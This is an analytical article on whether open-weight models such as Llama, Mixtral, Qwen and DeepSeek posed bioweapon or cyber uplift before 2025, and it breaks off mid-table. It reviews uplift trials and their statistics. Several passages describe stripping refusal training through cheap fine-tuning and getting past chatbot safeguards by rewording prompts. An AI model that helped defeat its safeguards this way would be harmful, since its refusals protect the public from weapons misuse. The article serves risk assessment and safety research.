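# Whether open-weight AI models had reached dangerous capability levels before 2025

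## What counts as a dangerous capability, and which open models existed

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. During 2023 and 2024, Meta, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek released a series of open-weight large language models, which can answer questions, explain technical subjects and write software. Their release started an argument about whether they could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Some researchers believed they already could, while others thought the models only repeated what a search engine would find. The two groups disagreed partly because they meant different things by "dangerous".

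### Open weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the file of weights has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers and lets customers send in questions, so it can monitor what they ask, cut off an account or change the model at any time. "Open-weight" is a looser label than "open-source". According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Someone would need both to rebuild the model from scratch, but can misuse it with the weights alone.

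Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have released them openly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this among five properties that distinguish open models. The developer and hosting websites can stop further downloads, but existing copies survive and users can share them. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in early 2023, but the weights leaked online within weeks. Mistral did not try to control access to its Mixtral model, which it released in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes, to evade control by any one party. Licence terms are also a weak control on how people use open models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked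 with Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

The safeguards on open-weight models are also unreliable. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can undo this with further training, known as fine-tuning. Some developers add a filter, a separate program that screens questions and answers. Meta published one called Llama Guard 3 alongside Llama 3.1, but a person running the model on a private machine can leave it out. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

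A risk assessment of an open model therefore depends mostly on what the model could do with its refusals removed. Users can also make the model more capable by fine-tuning it on specialist material or connecting it to software tools, so a test of the released version may underestimate what it can do. In 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case for its own open models through malicious fine-tuning, which means training a model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks.

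### Knowledge, uplift and attacks

Testers can easily find out whether a model knows hazardous things by giving it an exam. A good score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that anyone gains by asking for it, since much of the same material is on the public internet. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about pandemic pathogens, and suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier to an attack. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions may not convey.

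Whether a model makes a person better at a harmful task is a separate matter, and the usual word for it is uplift. It is a difference between two success rates:

uplift = (success rate with the model and the usual tools) − (success rate with the usual tools alone)

In a hypothetical trial, researchers give 100 biology students a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for a dangerous one. Fifty students have only the internet, and 10 succeed. The other 50 also have an open-weight model, and 14 succeed. The success rates are 20% and 28%, so the measured uplift is 8 percentage points.

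That figure is very uncertain. With groups of fifty, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +25 points, so the result is consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles a student's chance of success. A trial would need about 440 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 8 points. A finding of "no significant uplift" may therefore mean only that the trial was too small to detect one, and this problem affects much of the evidence from 2023 and 2024.

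Even with a large and certain uplift from a model, an attack still requires someone who wants to do harm, obtains materials, escapes notice and gets through every stage, including those where a text-producing model is of little use. Özcan and colleagues rightly warn against reading the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as proof of safety. Such attacks are rare with or without AI, so a few years without one would be likely whether or not the models were dangerous.

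### Marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model helps a person with a task, while marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. The size of the marginal risk depends on which tools and models one counts as existing.

Suppose the researchers in the invented trial add more groups, each large enough to give reliable rates, and the first two rates stay about the same.

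| What the students use | Success rate | Margin of the new open model (28%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 8 points |
| Internet and an earlier open model | 25% | 3 points |
| Internet and a closed chatbot whose safeguards fail | 27% | 1 point |
| Internet and a closed chatbot whose safeguards hold | 21% | 7 points |

Although the new model is the same in every row, a critic of open release can correctly quote 8 points and a defender can correctly quote 1. The last two rows also show that the marginal risk of an open model depends partly on how well other companies guard their closed models. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed release is safe in itself, because users have bypassed the safeguards on closed models too.

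Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing whether open models increase the risk of misuse. The assessor identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The remaining steps are to give evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biosecurity, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, but did not call them wrong.

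With this method, Kapoor and colleagues did find a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, which had real victims and no good defence. They rated the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it, defenders could use the same models, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. The low rating dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders keep better access than attackers to the best tools.

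The US government took up the same idea. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than all three of the risks from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation. This standard is demanding. NTIA said it was difficult to apply with current evidence, and its report, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult". Most research examined models that were already out, so proof of a danger might arrive only after the release that caused it. On 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released its largest model, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them.

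Comparing open models with earlier ones can also hide cumulative gains. If four releases in a row each score 3 points higher than the one before, none looks alarming, but the fourth stands 12 points above the starting level. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that small increases can add up to a substantial one. The earlier-model baseline suits a government deciding whether to stop one more release, but to judge whether open models had become dangerous by the end of 2024, it is better to compare them with what people could do without any language model.

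### Capability thresholds

AI companies define "dangerous" for their own use by setting capability thresholds in their safety policies. A threshold is a level of ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

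OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In biology, a model is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete that work without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. For Critical models, OpenAI's duties begin during development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar pair of thresholds. The lower one covers systems that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher one covers systems that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit for a novel weapon. Its baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,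 a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The company has since replaced that commitment with published plans and recommendations for the whole industry.

A threshold of this type specifies a kind of person, a baseline, an outcome and what the company must do if a model crosses it. It concerns uplift, and a model can cross it without adding marginal risk if an equally capable model is already in circulation. Neither company gives a number, so whether 8 points in the invented trial would be "meaningful" is a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The policies also bind only the companies that write them. Meta published its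 framework in early 2025, after releasing every Llama model discussed here.

### The models released before 2025

The table lists the main open-weight models released on or before 31 December 2024. Some are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their parameters (the "active" parameters) for each word or fragment of a word. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), the memory needed to run such a model grows with its total parameters, and the computation grows with its active parameters.

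| Release | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13 and 70 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | 47 (13 active) |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | 8 and 70 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek V2 | DeepSeek | 236 (21 active) |
| June 2024 | Qwen2 | Alibaba | five sizes, 0.5 to 72 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8, 70 and 405 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | seven sizes, 0.5 to 72 |
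| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 671 (37 active) |

These models differ too much for one verdict to cover them all, so a reassuring result for Llama 2 is little evidence about the models of late 2024. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 87.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with almost 50 times the computation of the largest Llama 2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave 88.5% for DeepSeek V3. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that is slightly more relevant to dangerous capabilities, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51.1% and DeepSeek V3 59.1%. The developers ran these tests themselves under slightly different conditions, but the improvement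 is still clear.

Size only partly limits who can use a model. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold, but anyone can rent suitable machines. The smaller Llama and Qwen models run on a good home computer.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, just after the cutoff for this question. R1 has the same parameter counts as V3, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning brought it level with OpenAI's o1 model, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields. The cutoff is a little artificial here, since DeepSeek had already used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning before V3 came out.

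One reading of the record is that these models were below any dangerous level. They knew a good deal but gave novices little that the internet did not. This reading has some support from OpenAI, which said in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, with safeguards removed, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The best open models of 2024 were roughly level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May of that year. The other reading is that the tests were too weak to show whether the models were dangerous, because they used too few people, exam questions in place of real tasks, or models that nobody had tried to push to their limits. If so, OpenAI's statement is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Both readings can also be true of different models, with Llama 2 safely below the dangerous level and DeepSeek V3 never properly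 tested for it.

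## Llama 2 and the 1918 influenza exercise

In October 2023, three months after Llama 2's release, Gopal and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reported on whether the model could help someone obtain a pandemic virus. Kapoor and colleagues later chose the group's *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* as an example of biosecurity research on open models. The paper contains a convincing result about safeguards and a much weaker one about dangerous ability.

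### The hackathon

Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level. Participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had reconstructed in the laboratory by 2005. They pretended to want the virus as a weapon and made that as plain as possible in their prompts.

Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, side by side. The ordinary version kept Meta's refusal training, while an "uncensored" version had been trained further to remove its refusals. Participants could use either model's answer to shape their next question and search the web for papers mentioned in the answers.

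Beforehand, the researchers had privately used published sources to work out several ways of obtaining the virus, and had listed the key information each required. They checked the participants' chat logs against this list. To avoid helping a real attacker, they published neither the list nor the full logs, but they offered further logs on request to readers with a legitimate interest. The precaution is reasonable, but most readers cannot check the scoring themselves.

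The ordinary model mostly refused, while the altered one mostly complied. No participant obtained everything on the list, though one came close. The altered model also invented citations and scientific facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

When participants failed to get a piece of information, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could provide it. They concluded that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, if that user could recognise and ignore wrong answers. That condition is demanding, because a person who can tell which answers are wrong already knows a fair amount of virology, and the researchers asking the questions had written the answer list. The 30-minute figure is an estimate of what the model knew, and the participants' logs are better evidence of what someone without the answers could get out of it.

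### What it cost to remove the refusals

Gopal and colleagues put the cost of the altered version at about $200, compared with the millions Meta spent on the original training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the whole Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 computer rental prices, which is roughly 30,000 times the cost of removing the safeguards. Only one person has to pay the $200, because altered models can be shared. Users had already published versions of some open models without safeguards within days of the models' release, so most people who wanted one only had to download it.

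Each hackathon participant put malicious questions to both models in the same session, so the difference in refusals almost certainly came from the extra training. Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio but was not an author of the study, wrote in his personal blog post *Public Weights?* (2023) that it demonstrated this point "pretty well".

If anything, the experiment made the ordinary model look safer than it was. Requests are easiest for a chatbot to refuse when users say they want a weapon, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. One of the study's authors later wrote in an online discussion that the team had also got past the ordinary model's refusals by rewording questions, without retraining it, and had obtained about as much of the key information as the altered model gave.

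The team spent about $20 more to train the altered model on virology papers, because they thought a determined attacker might do the same. They expected this to improve the model substantially but noticed no improvement. The revised version of the paper, dated 1 November 2023, reports this result without the underlying data, and the comparison seems to have been informal.

One $20 attempt to improve the altered model by training it on extra papers failed, which suggests that the model's answers came mainly from what Llama 2 had already learned. A critic of the study concluded from this failure that a developer could leave virology out of a model's original training and then release the weights safely. That conclusion is too strong, because $20 buys very little training and one failed attempt is weak evidence about what a skilled team with a real budget could do.

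### The missing group

Gopal and colleagues measured the success rate of hackathon participants who all had a language model. No comparison group worked with the internet alone, so the study could not measure uplift.

That rate was also zero, if success means obtaining the whole list, so the measured uplift could not have been positive whatever a second group had done. With so few participants, the true success rate could still have been considerable (with 0 successes in 17, the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 20%). Partial scores would have been more informative. If people with the model had found most of the list on average and people with only a search engine had found half, that would have suggested the model helped them find information.

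Informed people disagreed about what such a comparison would have shown. Some critics expected the model to do worse than an ordinary search because participants had lost time to facts it invented. Kaufman guessed that a group without a model would have done "quite a bit worse", but noted that bettors on a prediction market gave this only a 17% chance. Kaufman wanted a follow-up with a control group, and thought it was unclear whether the paper was about the removal of safeguards or the help that current models could already give.

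The fullest criticism came from 1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. *Propaganda or Science* checked every source on biological risk cited in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper that recommended caution about releasing the weights of highly capable models. 1a3orn argued that evidence against open release should show both that a model provides information people could not easily get elsewhere and that lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. On the second condition, 1a3orn compared the problem to nuclear weapons, where the scarce ingredient is refined uranium, so banning physics textbooks would achieve little.

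The influenza study meets neither condition. The researchers' answer list came from published sources, which shows that experts could find the information without a model, but it is unknown how much of it the hackathon participants would have found without one. The study also ended at a plan, and no one tried any laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a later trial that included both laboratory work and a comparison group without models. In that trial, 4 of 77 people with language models completed the core laboratory tasks, against 5 of 76 with only the internet.

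Kapoor and colleagues checked the study against their six steps and found that it completed only one, describing the threat, and partly completed another. The other four were missing, including any evidence of marginal risk. They also objected that Gopal and colleagues contrasted open models with closed ones without examining how often users get past the safeguards on closed models.

Even with a control group, a study with 17 participants would have been too small to detect anything but a large effect. If the researchers had recruited another 17 people with internet access alone, and 20% of such people would succeed, the model would have had to raise the success rate to roughly 65% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Larger trials with an internet-only group soon followed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the early ones found that people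 with and without a 2023 chatbot obtained weapons-related information at similar rates.

### The earlier classroom exercise

A study that some of the same researchers published four months earlier has the same gap. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an hour-long exercise in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Students without a scientific background, along with some instructors, asked chatbots how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, helped conceive both studies.

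| | Classroom exercise (June 2023) | Hackathon (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three groups of three or four | 17 people |
| Knowledge of biology | No relevant technical background | College to graduate level |
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and others, some of them open | Llama-2-70B, ordinary and altered |
| Time | One hour | One to three hours |
| Evidence | Each group's report at the end | Chat logs checked against a private list |
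| Group with internet alone | None | None |

The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic and gave information about how people obtain them. One group met no refusals, and the other two got past occasional refusals with techniques they found online. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic agents, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mostly because there is little public knowledge of which viruses would work.

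The evidence for such a broad conclusion was thin. In their methods section, the researchers called the work a qualitative classroom exercise and said it lacked detailed records and repeated prompts. The students could use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to tell which information came from the chatbots. The exercise is also of little use for judging open-weight models in particular, because each group used both open and closed models and the results do not separate them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared the exercise with three later studies of the same kind and found that it was the only one of the four without a comparison to internet access.

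Other people nonetheless relied on it heavily. 1a3orn found that a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI had cited it twice as support for the danger of capable models, and that a surprising number of other citations led back to it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited it for the claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens while evading safety protocols. The number of citations made the evidence look much stronger than it was. One co-author of the governance paper replied that the criticism of the biological literature it cited was valid. Other readers pointed out that the governance paper was mainly about future models, and that a footnote disclaimed the view that existing models were already too risky.

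1a3orn also objected to the funding. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder concerned about risks from AI, had given SecureBio about $1.4 million and supported several other organisations in the chain of citations. 1a3orn suspected that it had funded studies that could reach only one conclusion. Some readers thought this unfair, since Open Philanthropy generally let researchers choose their subjects and had also supported the institute of a researcher who argued that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. The study's lack of a control group is a flaw regardless of who funded it.

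### The reply about future models

In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, one of the study's authors accepted much of the criticism. The author wrote that including a group limited to ordinary search would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and that the team had considered this beforehand but decided against it "for various reasons". The author agreed that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts, but maintained that its main point, about more capable future models, was still valid.

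Even the researchers who raised the alarm did not claim that Llama 2 had reached a dangerous level. Their first abstract warned about releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models", while the revised one refers to "future, more capable foundation models". They wrote in the revised paper that current models had arguably not yet reached the point at which open release does more harm than good, but that future ones would.

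The argument about future models is that they will become something like a cheap private tutor in biology. People already use chatbots to learn things they could look up, because a chatbot gathers scattered material and explains it at the reader's level, and better models will invent fewer facts. Such a tutor can help plan an experiment whether the student's purpose is honest or not, and if its weights are public nobody can make it refuse. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years, and argued that anyone who declined should explain why weapons work would be different.

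The argument is serious, but very little of it depends on the hackathon. 1a3orn made this objection and added that similar reasoning would have counted against search engines, which also made scattered knowledge easy to find. The author called the first point "not an unreasonable criticism" and explained that a demonstration with real participants had seemed clearer to policymakers than an expert's opinion would have been. That is a fair reason to hold a demonstration, but it adds no evidence for the forecast. Gopal and colleagues did not say how fast models would improve or which obstacles a better model would remove, and Kapoor and colleagues faulted them for not examining such assumptions.

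1a3orn also argued that most questions that come up in laboratory work are innocent in themselves, and a closed chatbot will answer them. If a would-be attacker mainly needs a general biology tutor, closed models can fill that role too, so open weights add risk only through the few questions that nobody could ask innocently. The researchers could reply that these few questions matter most, or that some companies will learn to recognise suspicious patterns across many innocent questions, but neither study tested this.

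Part of the disagreement is about evidence that neither side could discuss in public. A SecureBio employee argued that people in the field often base their views partly on specific dangers they think are unsafe to describe. 1a3orn answered that researchers who want laws passed on the basis of private information should be especially careful with the evidence they do publish, and should invite trusted opponents to work with them. Both positions were compatible with using a control group. The study's author said the team might still be able to run one after publication because it had kept most of the details private.

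Gopal and colleagues proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophic damage that their models cause, and requiring them to carry insurance. More capable open models arrived quickly. Kaufman had thought it unlikely that Meta would release a Llama model at the level of GPT-4 in 2024, but in July of that year, nine months after the hackathon paper, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4's published score on the MMLU exam. The failures of the 17 participants with Llama 2, and the hours they lost to its invented facts, are therefore poor evidence about what the same people could have done with the open models of late 2024.

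## Controlled trials of attack planning, up to Llama 3.1

Unlike the influenza exercise, three trials published in 2024 included a group working with the internet alone. Two were published in January and one in July, and all three asked people to plan an attack on paper. Only the July trial, by Meta, tested a model known to be open-weight. None of the three found a statistically significant benefit from using the model. How reassuring these results are depends on the smallest benefit each trial could have detected, and Meta has not published enough for outsiders to calculate this for its trial.

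### Twelve teams at RAND

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial at RAND, an American policy research institute, in which teams of three played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams had the internet plus one of two chatbots, so 4 teams worked without a model and 8 with one. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person, compared with one to three hours in the Llama 2 exercise.

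Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans from 1 to 9. They scored alone, then met for two days to debate the highest and lowest marks, and scored again. A plan's overall "viability" was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a plan that was strong in one and very weak in the other still scored low. For example, one team with scores of 3.75 and 2.75 had a viability of √(3.75 × 2.75) = 3.21.

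| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the four teams without one. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such trials (p = 0.64). Researchers usually call a result significant when that figure is below 5%.

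Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams went back to ordinary searching. Chatbot B answered more readily, but its teams had to check its answers, and some thought it slowed them down. Mouton and colleagues did not name the chatbots, which were available in summer 2023, and they tested no model with its safeguards removed. This limits what their result shows about open-weight models.

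Three further teams worked on the third scenario with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, both among the three lowest scores of the fifteen plans. The other team was skilled at getting round a chatbot's safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of the fifteen. The chat logs and the team's own account showed that its plan came mainly from careful reading of academic papers rather than from the chatbot. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind the best of the ordinary teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. That is probably right, but differences between teams also make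 the results of a small trial imprecise.

### How large an effect a small trial can miss

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result when there is a real effect of a certain size. The table above contains enough to work it out for the RAND trial. The variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) is 0.34 among the four internet-only teams and 0.99 among the eight others. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then:

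√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) ≈ 0.46 points

Because there were so few teams, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.24 standard errors on each side of the measured difference, from −1.25 to +0.80. The trial is therefore consistent with chatbots making plans a good deal worse or raising the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3.

A measured difference had to be at least about 1.0 point to count as significant, and Mouton and colleagues gave the same figure for what their trial could detect. But a true effect of 1.0 point would produce a significant result only about half the time. The true effect had to be about 1.4 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. On RAND's scale, that is roughly the difference between a plan with "significant flaws" and one with "several modest flaws".

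Mouton and colleagues also wrote that a sample ten times larger could have detected a difference of 0.22. That sample looks too small, because the smallest detectable difference shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Based on the published scores, detecting a difference of 0.22 would take at least 16 times as many teams, and about twice that for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Suppose plans are graded only as pass or fail, and a trial has 15 teams, 7 with the internet alone and 8 with a model as well. If one of the 7 and 5 of the 8 produce a workable plan, the success rate is 14% without the model and 63% with it, but the p-value is 0.12 (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The researchers would have to report no statistically significant uplift, even though teams with the model succeeded more than four times as often.

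The next table shows how the required number of teams grows as the effect gets smaller. It applies to two groups of equal or nearly equal size and gives the effect in standard deviations, which measure how much teams in the same group usually differ. In the RAND trial, one standard deviation was about 0.9 points.

| True effect of the model | Total teams for an 80% chance of a significant result |
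|---|---|
| 1.6 standard deviations | about 15 |
| 1.0 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 128 |
| 0.2 | about 790 |

Low statistical power weakens only the comparison between the groups. In the RAND trial, the experts rated all 15 plans below the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7. This is fair evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not give teams enough help to produce a workable plan, although Mouton and colleagues accept that the participants may have lacked real attackers' expertise and that the study's design may have hindered them.

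Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023, which is a stronger claim than a trial of 12 teams can support. RAND went further in its publicity, stating that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement, since the trial had only measured how well people write plans. Mouton and colleagues are more careful near the end of the report, where they say that their results could not disprove the existence of a risk.

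### Small gains with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of an agent.

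Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the scoring guide. Its graders did not know which answers came from people with access to GPT-4. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary details) and innovation.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 were as accurate as experts without it. GPT-4 did not make experts or students faster, and innovation scores were low in every group. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

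The experts gained more than the students, but this trial cannot show that a language model is most useful to people who already know the subject, because the two cohorts used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts' results are more relevant to open-weight models, because a person who removes such a model's refusals can also get direct answers. It is not known how much the students would have gained from the research version.

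OpenAI noted that part of the trial's gain in completeness may only be extra text, because chatbots write long answers while people searching the web do not write down everything they find. Other features could have made the gains look smaller than they were. A participant who missed an early step received no marks for later steps that depended on it. Walsh pointed out that such a person could score about the same as someone who had found nothing correct, so useful help with the later steps might not show up in the scores. GPT-4 also had no web browsing or data analysis tools.

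### The argument over the significance test

OpenAI compared the groups separately for each measure, task and cohort, then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Without a correction, twenty tests would produce about one "significant" result on average even if there were no real effects. Correcting for the ten accuracy comparisons (five tasks in two cohorts) would lower the threshold to 0.5%, and correcting for all fifty comparisons across the five measures would lower it to 0.1%. With 25 people in a group, only a very large effect can pass a threshold that low.

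OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone, without the correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI should have used this test. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no particular hypothesis, and OpenAI needed only one test because it had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Marcus thought the company had probably made an honest mistake that understated the risk.

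Marcus is right about the main point. The footnote also allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty, if it refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 (it does not specify a cohort). OpenAI used one-sided tests, in which a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.68 standard errors above zero. For a gain of 0.88 to be significant, the standard error can be no more than about 0.52 points, so the 95% confidence interval is at its widest from −0.2 to +1.9. That range includes gains too small to matter, but also a gain of nearly two points on a ten-point scale, which most people would consider more than mild.

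Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, and Marcus compared this to winning five coin tosses in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, all five results would lean in its favour, so the true chance is higher than 1 in 32.

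Marcus also noted that on one task 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, against 1 of 25 without it, and described this as a fourfold increase. The difference is three people. If GPT-4 had no effect, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time. Marcus considered the question open and asked for a larger trial of experts with a single test chosen in advance.

OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance here. It wrote that the usual methods guard against false alarms, but that in a test for dangerous abilities, missing a danger may be much worse. It also admitted that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. Without that figure, whether a result is statistically significant does not show whether the gain is dangerous.

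A much later trial shows one way to deal with this. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 usable sets of results from non-experts, divided between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. They decided in advance to count uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range. Uplift had to meet both criteria when people planned with the model from the start and again when they used it to improve an existing plan.

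In biology, 49 participants planned with the model from the start and 90 without it. At the ordinary 5% level, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of the effect that a 15-team trial could detect with the same probability. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. However, they too used a Bonferroni correction, and their rule was strict because it required a model to pass in both comparisons.

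### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Of the 2024 trials, only Meta's directly tested a pre-2025 open model. Meta described it in the technical paper released with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Participants worked in teams of two. In "low-skill" teams neither person had formal training, and in "moderate-skill" teams both had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack, covering how the attackers would acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent.

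Some teams had only the internet. The others also had a Llama 3 model, which Meta had connected to more tools than the RAND or OpenAI participants are known to have had. The model could search the web, read PDF files, retrieve passages from several hundred relevant scientific papers, and run code. These tools strengthen the trial, because a determined user of an open-weight model could build something similar.

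Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each of the four stages on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. They discussed their scores in a structured process, as RAND's experts had, and Meta combined the results into one score for each plan.

Meta reported no significant uplift overall, for either model (Llama 3 70B or Llama 3.1 405B), or for either type of scenario (chemical or biological). After discussing the results with specialists, Meta judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

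| | RAND | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two unnamed chatbots | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Participants | 12 teams of three in the main comparison | 50 experts and 50 students, working alone | Teams of two, number unpublished |
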